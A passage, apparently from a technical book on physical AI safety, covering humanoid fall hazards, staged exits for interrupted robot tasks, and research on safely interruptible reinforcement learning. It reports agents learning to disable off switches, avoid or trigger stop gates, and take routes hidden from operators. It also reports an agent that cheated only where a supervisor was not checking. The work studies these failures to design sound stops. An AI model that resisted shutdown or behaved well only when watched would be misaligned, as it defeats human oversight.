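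The fall develops quickly. Treat the locked robot as a uniform rod of height L that pivots about the edge of its foot. If it starts from rest, leaning past its balance point by a small angle θ₀, the lean grows as

θ(t) = θ₀·cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(2L/3g)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The average height of current humanoids is 163 cm, according to Prather and Keller, which makes τ about 0.33 s. A lean of 2° grows to about 20° in one second. The top of the rod hits the floor at √(3gL), or 6.9 m/s, nearly 14 times the speed of the mug arm. The average weight is 66 kg, so this is a serious hazard for anyone nearby, especially a small child. Real robots bend and have uneven weight, but the rod gives the right scale.

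Prather and Keller found that most safety standards implicitly assume the robot has a fixed or naturally stable base. They identify one standard that doesn't exclude balancing robots, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, but it considers tipping only when the cause is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. The standard for personal care robots refers to stability tests for wheelchairs. There is no standard test of whether a robot recovers from a stumble reliably enough for that recovery to count as a safety function.

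They also doubt that failures per hour are the right measure. A robot can fall with every component working, because the floor was slippery or somebody bumped it at a bad point in its stride. They suggest measuring how often the robot succeeds at a manoeuvre under given conditions, as engineers do for automated cars. Safety standards also commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards. This is difficult for a humanoid, which may have to take another step or swing an arm before it can come to rest, and either could hit someone. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and likewise found that the main standards lag behind the technology.

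A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close part of this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid serving coffee in a café. A second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots. ISO lists the first part as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means committee members have begun to comment on it. An enquiry draft open to wider comment normally comes next, so publication is probably some way off.

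Some designers avoid the problem by having the robot lower itself before it stops. When Digit 5 detects a person, it avoids them, stops or sits down. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the centre of mass and, if the pose is stable, lets the robot switch off its motors without falling. For the average humanoid above, lowering the centre of mass from 0.8 m to 0.4 m halves the energy of a fall, from about 520 to 260 joules.

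Kneeling takes time, however. If it takes 1.5 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m before the robot is down, so the robot has to detect them from further away than that. A contact detector would respond too late, and kneeling after contact could bring the robot's weight down on the person it had touched. Legged robots therefore need to act on predicted harm even more than robot arms do. A video can't show how often the manoeuvre fails, for instance on a ramp or when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

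### Actions that can't stop halfway

Even a robot with a stable base may be partway through an action that it can't safely leave unfinished. Programmers call an operation *atomic* if it either completes or has no effect, like a bank transfer that never takes money from one account without adding it to the other. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions are not atomic, so stopping midway can create new risks.

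Suppose, for example, that an arm is pouring coffee at 50 ml per second into a 300 ml mug, and a halt is triggered when the mug holds 200 ml. If the arm freezes, the pot stays tipped and the mug overflows two seconds later. Turning the pot upright instead might take half a second and add at most 25 ml.

When two arms lift a tray together, stopping only one of them tips the tray. A handover is harder because it involves a person. If the gripper opens when the person is supporting only 2 N of the mug's 6 N weight, the mug falls. If the gripper stays shut after the person has taken all the weight, they have to tug at a full mug of hot coffee.

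Engineers can deal with this by dividing the task into stages and approving an exit for each one in advance. For making and delivering the coffee, a plan might look like this:

| Stage | Exit if a halt comes | When this exit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the mug | Brake and hold | The arm has pinned somebody's hand |
| Pouring | Turn the pot upright, then hold | The wrist motor has failed |
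| Carrying | Brake gently and keep the mug level | An obstacle is too close for gentle braking |
| Last centimetre above the coaster | Finish putting the mug down | Something is under the mug |
| Handing over | Grip until the person bears the weight, then release | The person is trying to pull a trapped finger free |

The last column matters because a surprise often means that the situation isn't the one the plan was made for. Finishing the last centimetre is sensible if the camera has lost its image, but not if the wrist sensor has detected a finger.

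Factories may already have some of these exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the positions equipment takes when it fails, and two industrial standards, ISA-88 for batch processes and PackML for packaging machines, but advises checking what they cover. An exit also has to suit the reason for the halt. If a customer cancels the coffee, a working arm could still deliver it safely but would no longer be authorised to, so the approved exit might be to put the mug on the nearest clear surface. Without a time limit, a robot could keep acting for a long time as part of an exit.

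Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing exit plans by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the plan. Random testing can miss brief stages. If a delivery lasts 10 s and the risky part of the handover lasts 0.2 s, each trial has a 2% chance of hitting that part, and an engineer needs 149 trials for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. It makes sense to add trials that target the transitions between stages.

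### Choosing a response for the full mug

An engineer could combine all this into a procedure:

1. For each stage of the task, list the states in which the robot can remain, and for how long.
2. When an alarm comes, rule out any response that depends on a part the alarm has put in doubt.
3. Rule out any response that would take longer than the time left before harm, unless it would at least soften the harm.
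4. Choose the remaining response with the lowest expected harm, including harm that the response itself may cause. If two are close, take the simpler one.
5. Set a deadline, after which a separate safety circuit carries out the simplest stop available.

In the carrying stage, the mug arm moves at 0.5 m/s. The mug can stand on the table indefinitely, but the arm can hold it level only while the motors and gripper keep working.

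Suppose the camera detects an unexpected box 20 cm ahead, with nobody nearby. The arm should brake gently at 1 m/s², which stops the mug in 17.5 cm, including the reaction delay, and raises the coffee at the rim by only about 4 mm. It should then hold the mug level and put it down if the way stays blocked. Setting the mug down first would take perhaps 3 s, and the mug would reach the box in 0.4 s. If the box is 12 cm away, the arm has to brake at 2.5 m/s² and risk a spill. If only a curtain has moved, well away from the arm's path, slowing to 0.1 m/s is enough.

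A different alarm can change which response is better. Suppose a spill is 50 times as bad as a needless stop and an injury is 1,000 times as bad. Cutting the power spills the coffee in 30% of cases, for an expected harm of 15. A controlled stop spills it in 2% of cases, for an expected harm of 1, but it might fail and let the arm injure somebody. If that happens once in 10,000 stops, it adds only 0.1, and the controlled stop is clearly better. But if the alarm suggests that a joint's motor isn't delivering the torque it should, the chance of such a failure might be one in ten, which adds 100. The arm should then cut the power and lock its brakes. The two responses are equally harmful when the chance is about 1.4%, so cutting the power can be better even if the motor is probably working.

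If the wrist force suggests a trapped hand, the arm should back away instead of holding still. The deadline applies to either response. A gentle stop takes 0.6 s, so if the joint sensors still show the arm moving forwards after 0.8 s, the safety circuit cuts the power, which probably spills the coffee.

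## Safe interruptibility: learning as if interruptions would not recur

If the mug arm is still learning, a halt can also change how it makes later deliveries. A late delivery brings it less reward, so it may learn to avoid the places where people tend to stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows when a robot can learn its task without also learning to avoid or seek interruptions.

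### The robot in the rain

Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6, and fetching earns 1 because it is more important. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip is worth 1 if nobody intervenes, but only 0.5 on average if people intervene whenever it rains. A robot that can't tell the weather before it leaves will therefore learn to stay inside and sort boxes.

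Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right rewards. But the robot learns about people's interventions as if they were part of the task, like a slippery floor. If it could disable its stop button, it might learn to do so to protect its reward.

Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data can create a different bias. Suppose people grab the mug arm whenever the mug is about to fall. Without those runs, the data would contain no near-falls, and the arm would learn that its grip is always good enough. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so in the training data the robot appears to have chosen to halt.

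### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts. The *initiation function* I is 1 when an interruption is called for and 0 when it isn't, with values in between allowed. The signal can come from a person with a remote control or from an automatic check, for instance that the robot is at the edge of a cliff. The *interruption policy* π_INT determines what the robot does in the meantime, such as standing still or stepping back. The third part, θ, is the probability that the robot obeys when I is 1. If π is the robot's ordinary policy, the probability that it takes action a in state s is

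θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

This formula resembles the one for a stop gate, but it mixes probabilities instead of motor commands. If somebody presses the button when θ is 0.9, the robot has a 90% chance of following the interruption policy and a 10% chance of carrying on as usual.

A robot that always obeyed stops could never learn what happens beyond a point where people always stop it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some stops, with θ starting below 1 and rising towards 1 as the robot learns. If people stop the robot on only some of its visits to a point, it can learn what happens beyond that point on the other visits.

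### What the learned policy has to achieve

Suppose that after t steps of learning with interruptions, people stop interrupting the robot for good. Let V(π) be the total discounted reward to expect from then on if it follows the policy π it has learned. Let V(π*) be the same quantity for the best possible policy in a world without interruptions, starting from the same point. The robot is *safely interruptible* if

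V(π*) − V(π) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1. This has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, given some suitable sequence of θ that tends to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time tends to zero.

A robot that earns as much as it can despite the interruptions may fail this test. In an example with a discount factor of 0.5, Orseau and Armstrong let a robot earn 0.9 at every step without being interrupted, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It could instead earn 1 at every step, worth 2, but only by entering a state where people may force it to take an action that earns nothing. If it obeys at least half the time, this option is worth less than 1.75. The robot therefore chooses the reward of 0.9, and however long it learns, it stays 0.2 below the 2 it could earn if there were no interruptions.

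The definition doesn't cover whether people can stop the robot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" for that ability, and recommends building the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop. The definition also doesn't forbid disabling the button, so a safely interruptible robot may well drive over the button if it lies on the robot's shortest route.

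### One update in Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward after taking action a in state s. After every step, they move one entry part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·target

Here α is the learning rate. The algorithms differ only in the target:

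Q-learning: r + γ·(highest Q in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ·(Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

Suppose the mug arm has just moved to a spot where people often stop it. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the step earned no immediate reward. In the next state, continuing is worth 10, while halting ends the run and is worth 0. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, whether or not someone stops the arm. Sarsa's target is also 9 if the arm continues, but 0.9 × 0 = 0 if someone stops it. If people interrupt half the runs, Sarsa's target averages 4.5.

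Suppose the arm could take a detour worth 6. With Q-learning, it keeps to the direct route, which it values at 9. With Sarsa, it takes the detour and avoids the place where people usually stop it.

Q-learning has this advantage only if the training data records the halt as the arm's own action. If the data records "go on" as the action and the halt as its result, going on yields no reward half the time. The value of going on then falls from 10 to 5, and Q-learning's target falls to 4.5 as well.

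Sarsa needs only a small change. In the version that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe-Sarsa, the arm still halts when interrupted, but the update uses an action drawn from its ordinary policy, as if nobody had intervened. The target is then 9 again, or slightly less on average because the arm sometimes explores by acting at random. If it picked one of the two actions at random 10% of the time, the average target would be 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, rising towards 9 as exploration decreases.

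The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa require bounded rewards and a finite number of states, all reachable from one another. The learning rates for each state-action pair must sum to infinity, so that learning never stalls, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while choosing actions at random less and less often.

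The robot can meet the exploration conditions by choosing an action at random with probability c/√n on its n-th visit to a state, and ignoring a called-for interruption with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. With m possible actions, it then tries each one with probability at least c·c′/(m·n). Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the robot never stops trying every action. With c′ = 1, it still has a 1% chance of ignoring a stop on its 10,000th visit. Another permitted schedule lets the robot ignore a fraction c′/log t of interruptions, where t is the total number of steps. With c′ = 1, that is about 7% after a million steps. Such rates might be acceptable for a request to pause, but certainly not for an emergency stop.

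### Several robots learning together

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that these results don't carry over directly to several learners. In its example, Adam and Bob each ride in a self-driving car that learns to arrive quickly without getting too close to the car in front. Adam is ahead and sometimes takes control to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam then can't brake safely when there is snow on the road, even though nobody has tampered with his brake.

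The original definition compares the learned policy with the best one. With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and the learners may never settle on fixed policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that every robot keeps exploring all states and actions, and that each update is independent of θ, given the current values, the state and the action. Q-learning meets these requirements if each robot can observe all the others' actions.

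Safe interruptibility fails if each robot sees only its own action. Suppose two robots each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match. The second robot always chooses left, but people force it to go right half the time. The first robot then learns that going left is worth 0.5 instead of 1, since it can't tell that an interruption caused the mismatches. The remedy is to tell every robot when any robot has been interrupted and to discard those steps. Discarding data is safe here because the chance of an interruption depends only on the state and action, not on how the action turned out.

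### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent moves across a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. It has to cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being held until the run ends, after 100 steps. It can also take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. An interrupted run loses about 100 points, so an agent that maximises its score does better on average by taking the detour.

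Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from its current behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not. However, they had to change Rainbow's program to record the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed. They also turned off a common feature that adds up the rewards of several steps before using an estimated value, because those rewards depend on what the agent did.

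Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms does not separate those that avoid interruptions from those that ignore them. It had seemed natural to conclude that on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of their current behaviour, avoid interruptions, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning ignore them. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to any rule that changes the agent's actions, including rules that inspect its whole policy. They then ran four algorithms on the off-switch test and on a smaller version of another test by Leike and colleagues, in which an agent can drink whisky for a small reward but then acts mostly at random and struggles to reach its goal.

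| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (updates like Safe-Sarsa) | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (ordinary Sarsa) | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still leaves the switch alone, although individual runs fluctuated between strategies. Whether an algorithm leaves the switch alone is determined by whether its learning target depends on the imposed action. The table also shows that ignoring interruptions has a drawback, because the same algorithms fail to learn that drinking will spoil their later actions. A robot trained this way might likewise fail to avoid damaging its gripper. The designer can train it to leave the switch alone and also avoid damage by recording stops as the robot's own actions and the effects of damage as part of the world, provided the program can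 tell stops from damage.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, made the test harder by using two kinds of interruption square, one belonging to an approved channel for stopping the agent and one not. The agent should disable only the unapproved kind. A standard actor-critic agent, the same general type as A2C, almost never did this, even when Hudson added rewards for accepting interruptions or forced the agent to accept the approved ones.

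### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee applies only in the limit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes it as specific to certain algorithms and not a general property of deployed agents. Reaching the limit can take a very long time, because interruptions take away the experience the robot needs. If people stop the mug arm on 99% of its visits to a shelf, it needs about 100,000 visits to get 1,000 without an interruption. At one visit a minute, day and night, that takes about ten weeks.

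The proofs also assume that the robot stores a separate value for every state and action. A real arm almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles, so it needs a neural network that estimates values for similar states together. Interruptions can then distort values even under Q-learning. If the network can't distinguish continuing from halting and gives both a value of 5, the target falls from 9 to 4.5. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may also fit the states that interruptions lead to at the expense of other states. They suggest training more often on steps taken long after the last interruption. Rainbow's result shows that a network can pass a simple test, but it doesn't extend the theorem to networks.

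Foreseeable interruptions are a more basic difficulty. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a robot that people switch off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. A mug arm that learned as if this would never happen might be halfway through pouring coffee at 2 a.m. We would want it to finish early without trying to prevent the shutdown, so it has to take the interruption into account when scheduling its work but ignore it when deciding whether to stay switched on.

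A robot that plans with a world model may also foresee unscheduled stops. If its model has learned that a person walking towards the button usually means the arm will stop, a planner that maximises reward has a reason to keep away from that person. Hudson objects that the 2016 approach works only if the state excludes the agent itself and the shutdown signal. But planning is not a problem by itself, since Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This planner uses the first model on its list that fits everything it has observed, and assumes that its own choices will be carried out. However, it needs unlimited computing power, and a world model trained on camera images of people pressing buttons would not include that assumption.

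Finally, the initiation function has to stay fixed while the robot learns. A person's signal or a laser scanner can meet this condition, but a stop triggered by the robot's own prediction error changes as its model improves.

### Policy gradients and imitation

Few of today's learned robot policies come from a table of values. Many engineers use *policy gradient* methods, such as the popular PPO, which make an action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than expected. An interruption lowers those rewards, so the robot becomes less likely to repeat the actions that led up to it, much as with Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy gradient methods can easily be made safe to interrupt.

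Recording the imposed action, which worked for Rainbow, works poorly for PPO. PPO compares how likely its old and new policies were to choose the recorded action, and neither policy chose the imposed one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore says that on-policy methods such as PPO must record the proposed action, which makes the filter part of the world the robot learns about. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested PPO with the imposed action recorded instead, and training on a simulated drone went clearly worse.

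Many engineers want the policy to adapt to automatic overrides. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy with PPO while a safety filter changes its actions, so that the policy learns to work with the filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) criticizes hard overrides because they give the policy little information about how to avoid the next one. If the same training also included stops by people, the policy could learn to avoid those too.

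A policy that learns purely by imitation isn't trained on reward, so being stopped gives it no direct reason to avoid the stop button. It can still learn from what people do after they take over. The imitation stage of *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) adds only the human-controlled parts of successful runs to the demonstrations, so a stop without a takeover adds no data. But if people regularly take over to steer round a puddle, the robot will learn to steer round it. That is usually what they want, but the learned behavior depends on where people intervened, so it doesn't fit the formal definition of safe interruptibility.

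Some systems combine imitation with rewards. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA on demonstrations, its own runs and human corrections. A second network, trained on the outcomes of past runs, estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If people halted the robot for 20 seconds at the same place in half of its runs, and the pauses stayed in the data, the expected time to completion from there would rise by 10 seconds, and the actions leading to that place would look worse. Amin and colleagues say that their estimator is less optimal than an off-policy one but simple and highly reliable. They report large gains in speed and success, but we can't tell from these whether the robot learned to avoid interruptions.

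The idea behind Safe-Sarsa can still be useful here. The training program could end a run at the stop and fill in an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned by going on. In the earlier example, it would use 10 instead of 0. Leike and colleagues mention a related proposal to finish interrupted runs in simulation. Either method depends on a good estimate, which is hard to get for places where people nearly always stop the robot.

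### When a stop carries information

If people carry the warehouse robot inside because rain damages its motors, it should learn to stay indoors on wet days. Orseau and Armstrong rule this case out by assuming that the reward is already correct. But real designers often omit something from the reward, and an interruption may be the first sign that they have.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained robots using interventions as the only reward signal. The step just before a person intervened earned −1 and every other step earned 0. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake late, whereas a car that tries to avoid interventions can learn to avoid that situation. On simulated tasks, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, a standard way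 of learning from corrections.

The method depends on people intervening mostly when the robot is doing badly. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene, assuming that people step in when they predict a failure. But *GAINS* (2026) notes that interventions are inconsistent, and the step just before one isn't necessarily the mistake. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty for an intervention over several steps before it, with the largest share on the last. It also penalises only the first few interventions in a run, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

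The more serious problem is that a robot can avoid interventions in good and bad ways. The mug arm could reduce its penalties by carrying the coffee more steadily, or by taking a route where the operator can't see it. Luo and colleagues' reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

Learning to avoid interventions can also hide a flaw in the reward. In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, an agent could cheat by exploiting such a flaw for extra reward, both in a simulation and in the real task. A supervisor tested the agent's policy in simulation and aborted the real task if it cheated in the simulation. Q-learning kept cheating in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable, although it earned less, because the designers could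 see that the reward was flawed.

It therefore seems best to keep the stop itself out of the reward and have a person decide whether the reason for the stop should change the reward. If the warehouse staff stopped the robot because of the rain, they can let it sense the weather and subtract 0.5 from the reward for fetching a box in the wet. A wet trip is then worth 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, while a dry trip is still worth 1, so the robot learns to stay in when it rains. If they stopped it only to change its battery, they can leave the reward alone.

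## Robots that learn under their own stop gate

When people stop the warehouse robot because of rain, the cause is outside the robot. A surprise gate, however, is part of the robot, and the policy's own jerky movements can trigger it. Engineers who train a robot with such a gate have to decide whether to treat a self-halt as an interruption, as one of the robot's actions, or as a feature of its environment, like a wall, because the robot learns something different in each case.

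### Interruption, action or environment

Suppose the mug arm's direct route to the coaster passes a curtain that flaps in the draught. This route delivers the mug on the third action, which is worth 0.81, as before. But on 30% of trips the curtain closes the stop gate, the stop latches, and the run earns nothing. A detour avoids the curtain but takes five actions, so it is worth 0.66.

If the gate counts as part of the environment, the direct route is worth only 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57, and the arm learns to take the detour. If the halt counts as an interruption, the arm learns as if the halt would not recur, so it values the direct route at 0.81 and keeps using that route even though the gate keeps stopping it there.

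Safe interruptibility calls for the direct route, because a policy is evaluated by how well it would do without interruptions. That makes sense when people stop the robot only during training. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps a car on the road during training but won't be there afterwards, so the car shouldn't learn to rely on being rescued. A surprise gate usually stays on the robot after training, and with the gate in place, the direct route earns only 0.57. A policy that takes a permanent gate into account will therefore often do better.

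Engineers could also make halting one of the actions that the policy chooses. Suppose the arm has to pass a wobbly pile of plates, with a 90% chance of delivering the coffee for a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of breaking the plates. If the reward for breaking them is −20, going on has an expected reward of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the arm learns to halt. If the designers forgot to include the plates in the reward, going on has an expected reward of 0.9 and the arm never halts. A policy that controls its own halts learns to halt only for harms that the reward includes, whereas a surprise gate is supposed to help with harms that the reward leaves out too.

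### Avoiding the gate and seeking it

Avoiding the gate is good if the arm learns to keep away from a shelf it used to hit, but the detour around the curtain only wastes time. The arm could also learn to work where its camera sees little, if the prediction errors are smaller there. Langlois and Everitt call this kind of incentive an *adversarial state incentive*, because the agent steers towards situations where overrides restrict it less. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, the agent instead changes its action in a given situation to avoid triggering the override. For example, an arm with a 2 N threshold might learn to push obstacles aside with 1.9 N.

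A robot can also learn to trigger its own stop gate. Suppose the arm loses 1 point per step, to encourage speed, and gains 10 for delivery. With 20 steps to go, finishing the job scores −20 + 10 = −10. If the arm instead jerks its wrist hard enough to trigger the gate, the run ends after one step with a score of −1, so the best policy is to do that at once.

A penalty of 12 for each halt would make tripping the gate worth −13, which is worse than finishing. But an arm that is still learning might drop the mug at the end of half its runs. Continuing would then be worth −15 on average, so halting would again be the better option. A larger penalty would solve this but would also strengthen the incentive to avoid the gate.

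### The end of a run or a cut in the recording

In practice, a small part of the training program often decides how the robot treats a halt. The program can treat the halt as the end of the run, called a *termination*, after which there is no more reward to come. Or it can treat it as a cut in the recording, called a *truncation*, and estimate what the robot would have earned by going on. For a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the learning targets are

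termination: r

truncation: r + γ·V(s′)

Suppose the arm's first action takes it to the curtain, where the rest of the delivery is worth 0.9. The target for that action is 0 if a halt there is treated as a termination, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it is treated as a truncation, the same as on a trip without a halt. If the arm halts there on 30% of trips, the average target falls to 0.57 with terminations but stays at 0.81 with truncations.

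Truncation also removes the reward for seeking a halt. In the example with 20 steps to go, jerking the wrist loses 1 point and leaves the arm with the same −10 ahead of it. The target for the jerk is therefore −11 (ignoring discounting), which is worse than the −10 for carrying on.

The distinction comes from work on time limits. Programmers often cut training runs short so that a robot can practise from many starting positions. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) pointed out that treating these cuts as real endings teaches the agent that no reward lies beyond them. They trained a simulated one-legged robot in runs of 200 steps, but at each cut they included an estimate of the reward still to come. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. They say the same method is valid for any early ending that the environment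 didn't cause. To apply it when a robot stops itself, engineers still have to decide whether the stop gate is part of the environment.

Researchers who train walking robots commonly use both treatments. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that estimating the value at time limits raised total reward by about 10 to 20%. Its training system also ends a run with a low reward when the robot's body or knees touch the ground. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from truncation and noted that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

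Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) also tested emergency stops directly in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They started with a policy that could already land a simulated spacecraft with some success. They didn't penalize it for being stopped, so further training should have left it unchanged. But when the program treated each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. An engineer could therefore accidentally teach a robot to avoid stops even after keeping them out of the reward.

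As with stops by people, V(s′) is hard to estimate where the gate nearly always stops the robot. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting positions, so an engineer might start some runs on the far side of the curtain. Treating a stop as a truncation can also be wrong. If the arm halts because it has just smashed the mug, delivery is no longer possible, and the program should record the loss as a real ending.

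### Hiding the halt from the learner

Truncation hides the reward lost to a halt from the learner, and some designs also hide the halt itself. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent earns reward by staying on a blue square, and people can press a button to move it away. With an ordinary button, the agent learns to walk over and disable it before returning to the square. The proposed button instead switches the agent to a virtual world in which it is still on the blue square, while the real machine moves away. The agent then has no reason to leave the square and disable the button.

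This is easy on a grid, where the virtual world needs only a few rules. For the mug arm, the virtual world would have to simulate camera images, contact forces and sloshing coffee well enough to provide useful training. The method also suits surprise stops poorly, because the robot halts when its model has failed to predict what came next. A simulation built from that model would probably be least accurate just after the halt.

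### Using the halt as a lesson

Other methods use the halt to teach the robot what to avoid. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot to respect limits on joint torque, contact force and other quantities. When the robot exceeds a limit, the program reduces all the rewards from that moment on by a fraction δ. For a single limit,

δ = p_max × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

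where the ratio can't exceed 1. Suppose a joint with a limit of 3 N·m applies 4 N·m, the largest recent violation was 2 N·m, and p_max is 0.2. Then δ is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, and later rewards count for 90% of their value. Ten such steps in a row would reduce them to 35%. The robot keeps moving throughout, because the termination exists only in the learning calculation.

The table shows the results for walking on flat ground in simulation. N-P3O is an existing method that adds penalties to the learning rule.

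| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| *CaT*, graded termination | 683 | 0.5% |

Full termination failed completely, probably because an untrained robot always violates some limit and so never receives reward to learn from. A surprise gate could cause the same problem, since nearly everything surprises a robot with an untrained model. The result suggests that the learning signal should be graded even if the gate can only be open or closed.

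The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise a robot could gain by ending its run. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method, adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and sets the result to zero if it is still negative. This removes the incentive to end the run, but a bonus for surviving can encourage a robot to do nothing. In one of Pardo and colleagues' tests without discounting, a simulated robot learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for not falling.

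The real robot also showed what may be avoidance. The version in the table often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. For another version, walking at the commanded speed was one of the limits, so not moving counted as a violation. That version succeeded in 85% of attempts but spent more time above the torque limit.

Penalising a robot for being stopped explicitly trains it to avoid stops. In the earlier RLIF experiments, a person's intervention was the only reward signal. Pronovost and colleagues tested this method on the simulated spacecraft, using an automatic supervisor that stopped the spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The policy learned to stay away from the ground, which avoided every condition for a stop but didn't land the spacecraft.

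Their own method, RIFT, also penalises the policy for departing from its starting version, which already contained some knowledge of how to land. With a supervisor that stopped poor actions anywhere, RIFT succeeded in 99% of landings and RLIF in 62%. When each stop came 32 steps late, RIFT stayed at 99% and RLIF fell to 1%. Late stops matter for self-halts because a monitor that waits for several large errors also stops the robot some time after the mistake. These tests used simulated supervisors, and RIFT helps only if the starting policy contains useful knowledge of the task.

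A halt indicates that something may be wrong, but a person's correction also shows what to do instead. Amin and colleagues trained the VLA on such corrections and its own experience, which more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. *BEE* (2026) trains a VLA to stay close to people's corrections where they are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary. It succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. These gains are good evidence for learning from corrections, but they don't show that a robot could improve as much from its own halts.

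Rewarding corrections can also make the robot seek them. Suppose a person takes over after each fumble, and the program adds a bonus of 1 to the corrected step so that the robot will copy it. A fumble leads to a state worth 0.5 for the task, and a smooth movement leads to one worth 0.8. If the program includes the bonus in its ordinary value estimate, with a discount factor of 0.9, the robot learns to fumble, because a fumble is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.35 and a smooth movement is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

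In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) prevent this by keeping two value estimates. The first includes the bonus for the corrected step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the second, which counts only the task reward. The bonus therefore can't spread back to the fumble, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. They found this separation critical for stable learning.

Their study also suggests that people and surprise gates stop robots for different reasons. Eight people supervised a simulated robot over 24 training runs. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and the value of its latest action hardly predicted when they would. A person may step in when a robot keeps missing the mug's handle in the same way, even if the robot's model predicts each miss accurately. The training data should therefore label the two kinds of stop separately.

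### Data that halts take away

A surprise gate stops a robot where its model is worst, and a stopped robot gathers little data about what would have happened next. If the gate stops the mug arm every time it touches a new kind of tablecloth, the arm repeatedly records the first contact but never learns how the cloth slides. Its model of the cloth stays poor, so the gate keeps stopping it.

Even rare needless stops can remove a lot of data from long runs. With a 0.1% chance of a needless stop at each step, about 90% of runs get past step 100 but only 37% get past step 1,000. The robot therefore gets the least practice at the end of the task, which for the mug arm is putting the coffee down.

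Pronovost and colleagues measured how stopping errors affected learning with RIFT. The table gives the share of successful landings after training. Its two columns aren't directly comparable, because the error rate for needless stops is the chance that a good run contains one, while the rate for missed stops is the chance of missing a stop at each step where one is due.

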